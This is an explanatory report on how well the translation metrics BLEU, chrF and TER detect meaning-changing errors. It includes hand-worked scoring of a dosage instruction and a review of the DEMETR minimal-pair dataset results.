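# Can BLEU, chrF and TER detect translation errors that change the meaning? The evidence from controlled tests

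## How the metrics score a translation and how they are tested

BLEU, chrF and TER are automatic metrics that score the quality of machine translations, so that developers can compare systems without paying people to read every sentence. All three measure how closely the machine's wording matches a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. None of them models what the words mean. If a translation leaves out one "not", nearly all of its words still match the reference, but a reader who follows it may do the opposite of what the original asks.

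To a degree, BLEU, chrF and TER can detect errors that change the meaning. Researchers who insert such errors on purpose usually find that the score worsens. But how much it worsens depends on how many words or characters changed, so an error that reverses an instruction can affect the score less than a harmless synonym. Metrics built on neural language models do better overall, but they also have weaknesses, and chrF has outperformed some of the most widely used ones at detecting wrong numbers.

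### Counting matching words and characters

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, the oldest of the three metrics, in 2002 as a quick and inexpensive substitute for human evaluation. It compares n-grams, which for BLEU are runs of n neighbouring words. For each n from 1 to 4, the program computes a precision, pₙ, which is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the count, crediting each n-gram only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system gains nothing by writing "the the the". The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions (the fourth root of their product) times a brevity penalty, BP. Without the penalty, a system could raise its score by translating only the easy words.

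BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c and r are the lengths of the output and the reference in words. The score lies between 0 and 1, and most papers multiply it by 100. Papineni's group designed BLEU for whole test sets, where it adds up the matches over all sentences before computing the precisions. The formula gives zero for a single sentence that shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so sentence-level versions smooth the counts.

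An example from *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) shows how BLEU is calculated. The reference reads "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the machine translation reads "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Ten of the translation's twelve words count as matches, because "Saudis" isn't in the reference and "the" appears twice in the translation but only once in the reference. Six of the eleven two-word sequences match, as do three of the ten three-word sequences and one of the nine four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four proportions is about 0.35, and multiplying it by the brevity penalty of 0.92 gives a BLEU score of 32.3 out of 100. Apart from the missing "American", the translation means the same as the reference, and it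 reads well.

Snover and colleagues used the example to introduce TER, the translation edit rate. They wanted a more intuitive number than BLEU, one that stands for the work a person would have to do to turn the output into the reference:

TER = number of edits / number of words in the reference

An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or shifts a run of words to another place. Every edit counts as 1, regardless of the word or the length of the shift, and punctuation marks count as words. A lower score is better, and 0 means an exact match. With several references, the program counts the edits to the closest one and divides by the average reference length. The Saudi sentence needs one shift ("this week"), two substitutions ("the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia") and one insertion ("American"), so its TER is 4/13, or 31%. Finding the smallest set of edits takes too much computation when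 shifts are allowed, so the program picks shifts greedily, one after another, and then computes the remaining edits exactly.

The paper that introduced TER acknowledges the metric's main limitation, that it "ignores notions of semantic equivalence". It proposes a remedy called HTER, in which an annotator makes a new reference for each output, usually by correcting that output until it is fluent and has the right meaning. In a trial on 100 Arabic sentences, each translated by two systems, this lowered the edit rate from 49.6% to 33.5%. Roughly a third of the edits TER had counted were therefore differences in wording that didn't need fixing. But the annotators needed three to seven minutes per sentence, so HTER can't serve as an everyday automatic metric. Ordinary TER can also understate a serious error, because it counts a missing "not" as one edit, the same as a missing "the".

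Maja Popović published chrF, the character n-gram F-score, in 2015. It replaces words with characters and looks at runs of one to six of them. The gain is largest in languages with rich inflection, where a word-based metric gives no credit for the right stem with the wrong ending. chrF uses precision P (the share of the output's character n-grams that the reference contains) and recall R (the share of the reference's character n-grams that the output contains), each averaged over the six lengths, and combines them:

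chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The parameter β sets how much more recall weighs than precision. At the usual value of 2, the formula becomes 5PR / (4P + R). *CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) tested that choice against human ratings of translations into English and Russian. The mean correlation was 0.562 for β = 1 and 0.574 for both 2 and 3. Popović kept 2 because too much weight on recall can cause problems in other uses; another team had found that tuning a system with β = 3 made its sentences too long. Dropped text lowers recall and added text lowers precision, so chrF tends to penalize an omission more than an addition of the same length.

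The same 2017 paper introduced chrF++, which adds single words and two-word sequences to the average and raised the mean correlation to 0.585. Word-based scores were often too low for sentences that people liked, and chrF++ was partly motivated by Popović's suspicion that plain chrF had the opposite fault, giving high scores to sentences that people had rated low. The plots suggested that it did, slightly. A fluent sentence with one disastrous word might well be scored this way.

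### Metrics that use a language model

Learned metrics use a neural language model instead of string matching, and some are also trained on human ratings. BERTScore, which is not trained on ratings, turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the word and its context. It then pairs the words of the output and reference whose embeddings are most alike, so "buy" can match "purchase". COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are language models trained to predict the scores that human raters gave to past translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the versions in use. COMET-22 takes the source, the output and the reference as input, and much of its training data comes from ratings that WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, collected from 2017 to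 2019. MetricX-25 is built on Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters, and was trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. Some learned metrics, such as COMETKiwi, are reference-free, which means they compare the output with the source alone.

The newest kind of metric is the LLM judge, a general-purpose large language model prompted to score a translation or list its errors. GEMBA is the standard example. In an English–Russian test in *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), the best set-up merged the answers of three models. It agreed with the error marks of professional linguists somewhat better than another linguist did, with an F1 score (which balances precision and recall) of 52.1 against 45.5, at about a twentieth of the cost. Researchers still widely use the older metrics chrF and BERTScore to compare systems, even though stronger metrics exist, so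 *REBEAL* (2026) includes both in its comparison.

### What agreement with human raters leaves out

Researchers usually test a metric by collecting human ratings of many translations and checking how closely the metric's scores match them. The most careful ratings come from MQM, the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues developed at Google and described in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators read each segment (a sentence or short passage) in the context of its document, highlight the errors, and give each one a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the segment's score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation slip adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. The team tried weights from 1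 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable system rankings with clear differences between systems.

*Error Span Annotation* (2024) gives annotators a plain rule for severity. An error is minor if style, grammar or word choice could be better, and major if it "seriously changed meaning" or makes the text difficult to read or less usable. Many MQM schemes also have a critical level. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical depends on the context and annotators would disagree about it, and WMT's published rules (2025) count critical errors as major. This is sensible for ranking systems, but it means that a translation error that makes a drug dose ten times too high can receive the same 5-point penalty as a badly mangled clause, so even the best human scores measure harm only coarsely.

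Better human ratings can change how both systems and metrics are judged. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-rate English–German translations from WMT 2020, one of the three human translations rose from last among ten entries to third, behind only the other two human translations. Several metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's original raters did.

Still, agreement with good human ratings does not show which errors a metric responds to, because it averages over everything that makes one translation better than another, and missing negations are rare. At segment level, the 2025 WMT organisers measured how often a metric ordered two translations of the same source as the human rater did, with an adjustment for ties. Averaged over 14 language pairs, chrF scored 0.554, COMET-22 0.539 and the language model GPT-4.1 0.489. Lavie and colleagues also ran a control, Sentinel-cand,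 a trained model that is given only the machine's translation. Without the source or a reference, it cannot tell whether a dose is wrong or a "not" is missing, yet it scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1. chrF's higher score therefore does not establish that it is the best of the three at finding errors. A metric can evidently reach a fair level of agreement through cues unrelated to what the source says, probably including fluency.

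The organisers called it surprising how well the string metrics did and could not fully explain it, though they suspected it was partly because the source texts were harder and longer. The string metrics no longer did as well in the WMT 2026 results, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces in a report on a family of translation models. In those results, evaluators based on large language models agree with human ratings clearly better than chrF and COMET-22 do. Neither year's ranking measures how a swapped pronoun changes any of these metrics' scores.

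Correlations also depend heavily on the texts. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with expert ratings for translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. On one text, nearly all the translations were good (mean quality score 95.2, standard deviation 4.8), and no metric correlated significantly with the expert ratings. On another, some translations were catastrophic and the rest were good (mean 79.9, standard deviation 26.2), and BERTScore's correlation reached 0.85. A high correlation may therefore show only that a metric separates catastrophic translations from decent ones, while the errors this report examines mostly occur in decent translations.

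Human raters also miss errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared the standard WMT annotation with annotation done under a more detailed protocol. The detailed annotation covered 90% of the errors marked in the standard one, while the standard annotation covered 21% of those marked in the detailed one. Some of the extra marks will be matters of taste, and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement among human annotators on fine-grained judgments generally. But if raters overlook an error, a metric gets no credit for penalising it and may even be marked down.

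### Inserting one error at a time

A controlled test avoids most of this because the experimenter creates the error. The experimenter starts with a source sentence, a reference and a reasonably good machine translation, then copies the translation and inserts exactly one mistake. The two versions form a minimal pair. No one needs to rate them, because the version with the added mistake is worse by construction, and any change in the score is the effect of that mistake. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built a large collection of such pairs, *DEMETR*, whose examples illustrate the errors that matter most here.

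| Error | Good translation | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | She is in custody pending prosecution and trial | She is pending prosecution and trial |
| Wrong number | established in 1979 | established in 1997 |
| Wrong name | presenter Stephen Colbert | presenter John Oliver |
| Negation | committee recommended the resignation | committee didn't recommend the resignation |
| Antonym | unable to relieve the pain | unable to relieve the pleasure |
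| Gender | He has been unable | She has been unable |

Karpinska and colleagues class the omitted phrase as a major error and the other five as critical, meaning that they lose crucial information or add false information that a reader cannot recognise as such. Most of the faulty versions read smoothly, and the changes to the text are tiny. For example, "she" contains "he". "1997" has the same four characters as "1979", so chrF's single-character matches are unchanged and only some matches of longer sequences are lost.

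The machine translation in a minimal pair usually differs from the reference, which leads to ties. Suppose the reference has "purchase" and the machine wrote "buy", a synonym. BLEU and TER count "buy" as a mismatch. If the experimenter changes it to "sell", the word is still a mismatch, so neither score changes, even though the sentence now means the opposite. How a study treats ties therefore affects its results. Karpinska and colleagues give a metric no credit for a tie, because they require it to score the better translation strictly higher.

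Minimal pairs are precise but somewhat unrealistic. Test designers choose the errors, so the results don't measure how often a real system makes them. This limitation is greater for challenge sets, the wider class of tests that check how metrics handle particular kinds of error, with or without minimal pairs. WMT (2026) invites researchers to submit examples that current metrics "fail to identify or score correctly". Such a collection is useful for showing that a weakness exists, but it will exaggerate how often the weakness matters in ordinary text.

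### Detection, proportion and visibility

"Does the metric catch the error?" can mean three different things, and a metric may pass on one and fail on another.

The least demanding test is detection, which a metric passes if it gives the faulty translation a lower score than the good one. Detection accuracy is the share of minimal pairs that the metric orders correctly. Random guessing would get 50%. Detection accuracy does not depend on the size of the score difference, so a metric that lowers its score by a hundredth of a point for every reversed instruction has perfect detection accuracy.

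Proportion to harm asks for more. A wrong year in a consulate's history should cost more than a missing full stop, and a "not" dropped from a safety warning should cost more still. Raw scores do not allow the comparison across metrics, because the scales differ: chrF runs from 0 up to 100, while MetricX-24, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) notes, gives a perfect translation 0 and the worst possible one 25. Karpinska and colleagues deal with this by dividing the drop that an error causes by the drop that an empty translation causes:

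z = (score of good version − score of faulty version) / (score of good version − score of empty translation)

A z of 0.05 means that the inserted error worsened the score one twentieth as much as replacing the whole translation with an empty one would have. In practice, the empty translation is a single full stop, since most metrics reject empty input. The ratio is a rough estimate because it depends on the score each metric gives that full stop. It is most reliable for comparing errors within one metric. If a repeated word gets a higher z than a reversed claim, the metric is penalizing the less serious error more heavily, whatever its scale.

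Visibility at system level is whether an error still shows when the scores are used to compare translation systems over a whole test set, which is their main use. Even a drop in proportion to the error's seriousness can become too small to notice in that comparison. Suppose a metric averages its sentence scores, and a missing negation lowers a sentence's score by five points. If a system makes this error in one sentence out of two hundred, its average falls by 0.025 points. Another system that never drops a negation could still score lower because its choice of synonyms is slightly further from the reference.

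## One dosage instruction scored by hand

Suppose the reference translation of a sentence in a patient leaflet is "The patient should not take more than 50 mg of the drug each day." It has 15 tokens, counting each word, number and punctuation mark as one. One translation system writes 500 instead of 50. Another leaves out "not". A third translates the sentence correctly but uses "must" for "should" and "per" for "each". For each version, the table gives the number of n-grams that match the reference and the total number of n-grams.

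| Translation | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU | chrF | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 for 50 | 14/15 | 12/14 | 10/13 | 8/12 | 80.0 | 96.1 | 6.7% |
| "not" left out | 14/14 | 12/13 | 10/12 | 8/11 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 6.7% |
| "must" and "per" (correct) | 13/15 | 10/14 | 7/13 | 6/12 | 63.9 | 71.6 | 13.3% |

The correct translation scores worst on all three metrics. (For TER, lower is better.)

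For the BLEU column, the number 50 is part of one single-word match, two two-word matches, three three-word matches and four four-word matches. Writing 500 instead removes all ten. The four precisions then multiply to 80/195, whose fourth root is 0.800. When "not" is dropped, the 14 remaining words all match, and only the sequences that span the gap fail. The fourth root is then 0.865, and the brevity penalty of e^(1 − 15/14), or 0.931, lowers the score to 0.805. In the paraphrase, two words fail to match instead of one, and the precisions multiply to 1/6, which gives 0.639.

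chrF counts runs of characters after removing the spaces. The reference then has 52 characters, which gives 51 runs of two, 50 of three, and so on down to 47 of six.

| Translation | Matching runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 characters | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 for 50 | 52, 51, 49, 47, 45, 43 | 0.946 | 0.965 |
| "not" left out | 49, 47, 45, 43, 41, 39 | 0.945 | 0.888 |
| "must" and "per" (correct) | 45, 39, 36, 33, 30, 28 | 0.753 | 0.707 |

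The extra zero adds one character and breaks up only a few of the longer character sequences, so a translation with a tenfold overdose still scores 96.1 on chrF.

These BLEU and chrF scores use the default settings of SacreBLEU, the standard scoring tool. Its default for TER leaves the full stop attached to "day", which makes 14 words instead of 15 and changes the three TER scores to 7.1%, 7.1% and 14.3%, but not their order.

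### Every word has the same weight

Leaving out the "the" before "drug" instead of the "not" gives "50 mg of drug each day", which is slightly clumsy but safe. This version has a BLEU score of 80.5, a chrF of 89.8 and a TER of 6.7%, exactly the same as the version without "not". The scores match because both words have three letters and are well inside the sentence, and nothing else about the words affects the calculation.

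The scores also don't reflect the size of a dosage error. Writing "50 g" for "50 mg" multiplies the dose by a thousand, but BLEU (80.0) and TER (6.7%) are the same as for the tenfold error. chrF is slightly lower, at 93.2, but only because losing a character lowers recall more than adding one does.

What does affect BLEU is where the word stands and how long the sentence is. For one wrong word with at least three words on either side, in a sentence of N tokens that otherwise matches the reference, the formula reduces to:

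BLEU = ((N − 5)(N − 7) / (N(N − 2)))^(1/4)

At N = 15 this gives the 80.0 in the table. At N = 30 it gives 91.0, so the same overdose lowers BLEU less than half as much in a sentence twice as long. An error near the start or end of a sentence lowers BLEU even less, because fewer n-grams contain the word. If the reference is "Never take more than 50 mg of the drug each day" and the translation begins with "Always" instead, BLEU is 90.4, even though the sentence is shorter than the original example and the change reverses the advice.

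### Harmless rewording can cost more than a fatal word

The correct translation ranks below the dangerous ones on BLEU and TER only when it contains both synonyms. With "must" as the only synonym, its BLEU is 82.4, slightly better than for either error, and its TER is 6.7%, the same as for both. These two metrics therefore penalize one harmless synonym about as much as one fatal wrong word, and the ranking depends on which system happened to use more synonyms.

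chrF needs only one. "Must" shares few character runs with "should", and replacing the one with the other brings chrF down to 84.0. That is a loss of 16 points, about four times the loss from the tenfold overdose and half as much again as the loss from the missing "not". Matching characters instead of words does nothing for synonyms that look different, and it makes errors that look alike very cheap.

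### Errors that leave the score unchanged or raise it

So far every error has at least made the score worse, but this stops being true once the translation also differs from the reference in ways that don't change the meaning.

Changing "must" to "need" in the correct paraphrase, "The patient must not take more than 50 mg of the drug per day", turns a strict limit into a statement that more than 50 mg isn't required. As with "buy" and "sell" earlier, one mismatch with the reference replaces another, so the two versions tie on BLEU (63.9) and TER (13.3%). chrF rises from 71.6 to 73.0 because "need not", unlike "must not", shares the character sequence "dnot" with the reference's "should not" once spaces are removed.

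Deleting an unmatched word can also improve the score. Suppose the system writes "The patient should never take more than 50 mg of the drug each day". This is correct, but "never" isn't in the reference, so BLEU is 80.0. Deleting "never" leaves the version that tells the patient to exceed the limit, and BLEU rises to 80.5. The deletion removes a mismatched word and the mismatched sequences around it, which raises the score slightly more than the brevity penalty lowers it. TER stays the same because one substitution becomes one insertion. Only chrF falls, by 0.2 points.

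In ordinary use, the effect on BLEU can be larger. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues computed the brevity penalty over the whole test set rather than sentence by sentence, to avoid punishing small length differences in short sentences. If the other translations in the set are slightly longer than their references, there is no penalty. Dropping "never" then raises the n-gram part of this sentence's score from 80.0 to 86.5, with no penalty to offset the gain.

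### The same words in another order

BLEU was meant to tolerate differences in word order, and it does this by checking only whether an n-gram occurs in the reference, never where. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), worked out how much freedom that leaves. Cut a translation wherever two neighbouring words do not form a matching pair. The pieces can then go in any order without losing a single match, since no matching n-gram crosses a cut. A translation of k words with b matching pairs falls into k − b pieces, so the number of orders that score at least as well is:

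(k − b)! = (k − b) × (k − b − 1) × … × 1

"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" uses an example sentence about a prisoner led to a plane, with 18 tokens and 10 matching pairs of adjacent tokens. Keeping those pairs together leaves 8 pieces, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, nearly all of them gibberish. The paper also plots the number of possible orders for every sentence from one of the best-scoring systems in a 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency. For some sentences, the number exceeds 10^73.

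Most such reorderings are nonsense that no system would produce, but some are fluent and false. Let the reference be "Police say the driver struck the cyclist before dawn on Sunday", and compare two translations:

- According to police, the driver hit the cyclist shortly before dawn on Sunday.
- According to police, the cyclist hit the driver shortly before dawn on Sunday.

Both versions have 15 tokens and match the reference in nine single words, six pairs, three triples and two four-word sequences, so both get a BLEU score of 31.5. Swapping "the driver" and "the cyclist" doesn't change the score because both phrases have unmatched tokens on either side (the comma, "hit" and "shortly"). By the formula, 9! = 362,880 orders of these words score at least as high on BLEU. TER handles this case better because it counts two more edits for the swap. chrF scores the false version more than a point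 higher because, by coincidence, "driver shortly" and "driver struck" both contain "drivers" once the spaces are removed.

Callison-Burch and colleagues presented the argument as a theoretical point about artificial variants, and they noted that the number of variants shrinks as translations get closer to the reference. The version with 500 mg, for instance, has 12 matching pairs out of 15 tokens, so it allows only 3! = 6 orders, and the other five are not sensible sentences. Today's systems also rarely scramble their output, so the huge factorials are mainly evidence about the translations of 2005. The example of the driver and the cyclist is a better guide to the problem that remains, since it needs only a synonym for the verb and a little rewording on either side.

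### Would several references solve the problem?

The usual reply to examples like these is that they misuse BLEU. Papineni and colleagues designed it for several references by different translators, so that a legitimate word choice would probably appear in one of them. They also said that "scores on individual sentences will often vary from human judgments", and that BLEU only has to match human judgments on average over a test set. They expected the effects of chance differences in wording to cancel out when all systems are scored against the same references.

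The dosage example supports part of this. With an added reference that reads "The patient must not take more than 50 mg of the drug per day", the correct paraphrase scores 100 on BLEU and chrF and 0% on TER. The two dangerous versions keep their old scores, so the correct paraphrase now ranks above both.

But the gap opened only because the good translation's score rose. An extra reference can add matches but not remove them, so a faulty translation's BLEU score can only stay the same or rise, apart from small changes in the brevity penalty. The versions with 500 and without "not" already had the closest reference a faulty translation can have, one that differed only at the error, and they still scored about 80. The version missing "the" and the version missing "not" still tie.

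Adding a reference sometimes raises the faulty translation's score. A translator might naturally supply "The patient should take no more than 50 mg of the drug each day" as another reference. The translation without "not" then matches "The patient should take" in the new reference and "take more than" in the old one, and its BLEU score rises from 80.5 to 86.6. Its chrF score, which uses only the closest reference, rises from 89.8 to 91.3. Callison-Burch and colleagues had warned that BLEU can combine matches from different references in this way, and that this becomes more likely with each reference added.

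They also found a real example in the 2005 evaluation, where each sentence had four references. The sentence reported that Iran's Kharazi would boycott a conference. One system's output omitted the boycott and contained a garbled passage about "Kharazi's statements to the conference". Another entry, made with help from English speakers who chose among machine translations of the phrases and edited the result, correctly said that Kharazi would not attend. The garbled version had 27 matching words, 20 matching two-word sequences, 15 three-word sequences and 10 four-word sequences, while the correct one had 24, 19, 15 and 12. The four references did not cover "will not attend" as a wording of "would boycott". Two judges, rating how much of the meaning each version conveyed on a scale from 1 to 5, gave the garbled version 3 and 2 and the correct one 5 and 4.

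Larger measurements agree that the wording of the reference matters enormously, and they are less clear on how much extra references help. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, give a Czech translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" together with 13 good references. Depending on which reference they used, the same translation had a BLEU score anywhere from 10 to 100. The tenfold overdose cost 20 points. (The learned metric COMET-20 also varied, from 78 to 131 on its own scale, so the problem isn't confined to string metrics.)

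They then measured agreement with human ratings of single sentences using Kendall's τ, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. BLEU reached 0.109 with the best single reference and 0.134 when they averaged its scores over four. chrF rose from 0.128 to 0.147 and TER from 0.114 to 0.124. Adding references beyond about seven brought negligible gains. COMET-22 reached about 0.19 with any one of the four, so paying for four references instead of one closed less than a third of the gap between BLEU and COMET-22. The English–Czech data set was small, but all three string metrics improved with more references.

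Extra references may not help at all when the task is to rank whole systems. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) compared BLEU's rankings of 22 English–German systems with human rankings. The τ was 0.72 with the original reference, 0.76 with a newly commissioned one, and 0.75 with the two pooled. A single reference that linguists had reworded as much as they could raised it to 0.79.

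They attribute this to which n-grams match. With the original reference, the winning system's most frequent four-token match, at 28 occurrences, was the German for ", he said." With the reworded reference, the most frequent matches included a place name, a person's name and "7.5 magnitude earthquake". Rewording keeps names and numbers but changes stock phrases, so it shifts some of the weight onto content without any change to the formula. A dose would probably get more weight as a result. A "not" is less likely to, because rewording can easily turn it into "never", "no more than" or "avoid".

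The more direct remedy is to give words different weights. Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, considered it a serious problem that BLEU does not model which words matter, and one that using several references does not address. They weighted each match by how characteristic the word was of its text. In one weighting, a word that occurs once in a text gets a weight of ln(N/n), where N is the total number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. On French–English news translated by four systems, BLEU correlated at 0.59 with human ratings of how much meaning came across. The share of the reference's words that each system recovered correlated at 0.84 to 0.87 when weighted this way, and at 0.91 to 0.92 under a related weighting. With only four systems, none of these correlations is statistically significant.

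NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001) had already listed information-weighted counts as one difference between the NIST scoring tool and BLEU. Another listed difference affects how wrong numbers are scored. The NIST tool kept "$1,234.56" as one word, while BLEU split it into six tokens. If the system had written "$9,234.56", five of those six tokens would still match.

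Frequency weights would help detect the dosage error, much as a reworded reference would. In a collection of 100 texts, a number that appears in only one text gets a weight of 4.6. A word that appears in 80 gets 0.22, and "not" is probably about that common in news articles of 350 words. In Babych and Hartley's example, "had" gets 0.56 and "confrontation" gets 5.9. A metric weighted this way would penalize 500 in place of 50 more heavily than BLEU does, but would barely penalize the missing "not".

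## DEMETR: 35 kinds of error inserted into good English translations

DEMETR, a dataset by Karpinska and colleagues, measures how often metrics miss errors like the reversed instruction in the worked examples. It contains about 31,000 minimal pairs covering 35 kinds of change to an English translation, and the researchers tested 14 metrics on it. For critical errors, BLEU rated the better translation higher in 80.3% of pairs, TER in 72.6%, chrF in 91.1% and COMET in 96.2%. Results varied widely by type of error. BLEU detected nine in ten inserted negations but only two in three antonyms, and both BLEU and chrF detected wrong numbers more often than COMET did.

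### Building the pairs

The team started with 1,000 sentences, 100 in each of ten languages: French, Italian, Spanish, German, Czech, Polish, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Half came from WMT test sets and half from FLORES, a benchmark of sentences translated into many languages. Each sentence had a human English translation of 15 to 25 words, which served as the reference. Shorter sentences offer fewer places to put an error, and the upper limit kept lengths similar across languages. The team checked the sentences by hand and threw out bad ones. In one WMT pair, the Japanese called Honshu the seventh largest island in the world, but the English made it sound as if Japan were that island.

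Google Translate produced the English versions in May 2022. The team edited or replaced any that contained a critical error, and used DeepL or GPT-3 where Google's output was exceptionally poor. The resulting translations were more or less correct but worded differently from the reference.

For most kinds of error, software found a suitable word to change and a person checked the result. People made the harder changes themselves, including the negations, the wrong numbers and the antonyms (with suggestions from GPT-3). They tried to keep the errors plausible, so someone reading only the English usually could not notice them. For example, a wrong month was still a number from 1 to 12, and they did not change "1920" to "1940" in "from 1920 to 1930", because the sentence would have contradicted itself.

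Of the 35 changes, 11 concern accuracy, 8 concern grammar and cohesion, 7 concern spelling, punctuation and capitals, and 5 are omissions that damage both meaning and grammar. The other 4 are baselines: an empty translation, an unrelated one, the same words shuffled, and the reference itself. Karpinska and colleagues classify 10 of the changes as critical.

Some errors can't be inserted into certain sentences. For example, a sentence must contain a number before that number can be changed. The published files have 1,000 entries for each error, and Karpinska and colleagues flag the entries where the change was impossible. They don't report how many entries remain, but their statistical tests imply 372 pairs for wrong numbers and 113 for gender.

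### Accuracy across all the errors

The table gives detection accuracy in percent for nine of the 14 metrics. A tie counts as a failure.

| Metric | Critical errors | Major errors | Minor errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3 | 83.4 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| TER | 72.6 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 69.4 |
| chrF | 91.1 | 90.9 | 81.2 | 87.5 |
| chrF++ | 91.3 | 92.2 | 83.7 | 88.8 |
| COMET | 96.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
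| BLEURT-20 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| BERTScore | 98.1 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| PRISM | 98.7 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| COMET-QE | 84.5 | 76.7 | 89.9 | 85.2 |

The paper has separate rows for CHRF and CHRF2. CHRF2 must be chrF++, the variant that also counts single words and word pairs, because Karpinska and colleagues cite Popović's 2017 paper for it and Popović's 2015 paper for CHRF. Elsewhere, "chrF2" usually means plain chrF with β = 2. COMET here is a version from WMT 2021, older than COMET-22, and COMET-QE is its reference-free counterpart. PRISM uses a translation model to estimate how probable the output is as a paraphrase of the reference.

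Karpinska and colleagues call the string metrics' performance "alarmingly bad". That is a little harsh for the overall column, which includes changes that have little to do with meaning and that some of these metrics ignore by design. A metric that ignores a change scores 0% on it, not the 50% that guessing would give, because ties count as failures. TER, with the settings used, ignores capital letters, so it scored 0% when the team put a whole sentence into lower case. BLEU separates punctuation from words before counting, so it detected only 18.6% of cases where the team had put spaces around the punctuation. METEOR, another string metric, gives credit for words with the same stem, and it detected 29.3% of wrong endings such as "administrate" for "administration".

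The critical column is a fairer test of meaning. BLEU still fails on about a fifth of the critical errors and TER on about a quarter, and both detect major errors more often than critical ones. chrF is far better than either, and clearly better than COMET-QE.

Neural metrics are not always better than BLEU and chrF. When DEMETR replaced the translation with an unrelated sentence, COMET-QE preferred the correct translation only 55.6% of the time, while BLEU and chrF always did. COMET-QE also preferred translations without their final punctuation mark in 88% of cases. Its lack of a reference doesn't fully explain these results, because PRISM-QE, the reference-free version of PRISM, reached 96.7% on critical errors.

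### Which errors the string metrics miss

The next table gives the results by kind of error, again in percent. The numbers of pairs are approximate and come from the degrees of freedom of the paper's statistical tests.

| Error | Pairs | BLEU | chrF | TER | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 983 | 65.4 | 83.8 | 64.9 | 97.0 |
| Wrong gender | 113 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.2 | 96.5 |
| Wrong number | 372 | 89.0 | 96.5 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
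| Wrong name | 684 | 90.5 | 98.7 | 83.8 | 98.8 |
| Negation | 999 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 99.4 |
| Added word | 1,000 | 93.0 | 89.4 | 80.3 | 93.3 |
| Omitted verb | 966 | 61.7 | 80.7 | 46.8 | 98.8 |
| Omitted adjective or adverb | 923 | 70.1 | 84.2 | 53.7 | 91.5 |
| Omitted noun | 973 | 71.2 | 88.9 | 63.9 | 99.2 |
| Omitted subject | 979 | 74.1 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 98.5 |
| Omitted prepositional phrase | 890 | 79.2 | 93.1 | 76.1 | 95.5 |
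| Omitted name | 677 | 80.4 | 97.5 | 72.7 | 98.5 |

An antonym can reverse a sentence's meaning as completely as a negation can, but BLEU detects negations far more often. An antonym produces a tie when the word it replaces wasn't in the reference, as with "buy" and "sell". This happens a lot because two good translators tend to choose different adjectives and verbs.

In an example that Karpinska and colleagues publish with the dataset, BLEU detects an antonym only because the original word happens to be in the reference. The reference reads that European nations "have refused to repatriate" captured fighters. The machine translation has "have refused to send home", and the faulty version changes "refused" to "agreed". With SacreBLEU's default settings, the good translation scores 48.9 and the faulty one 45.0. If the system had written "declined" instead of "refused", the correct translation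 would also have scored 45.0, and changing "declined" to "agreed" would have left the score the same. Even with "refused", reversing the meaning lowers the score by about 4 points, while harmless differences in wording had already lowered it by 51.

A negation such as "didn't recommend" for "recommended" changes one word and adds another. The added word makes the output longer without adding a match, and it can break up sequences that did match. BLEU therefore usually falls, even if the neighboring words already didn't match.

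Adding a word doesn't always lower BLEU. When a translation is shorter than its reference, an extra word reduces the brevity penalty. For example, adding an unmatched word to the front of a 17-token translation with a 20-token reference lowers the n-gram part of the score by 6.1% but raises the brevity multiplier by 6.8%, so BLEU rises very slightly. Cases like this probably account for some of the added words that BLEU missed.

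BLEU does well on some errors that look subtle because its score depends on how much text changed, and these errors change several words or word pairs. It detected 92.3% of wrong verb aspects, such as "is being" for "has been", and 97.4% of statements turned into questions. COMET detected 89.4% and 96.1%, respectively.

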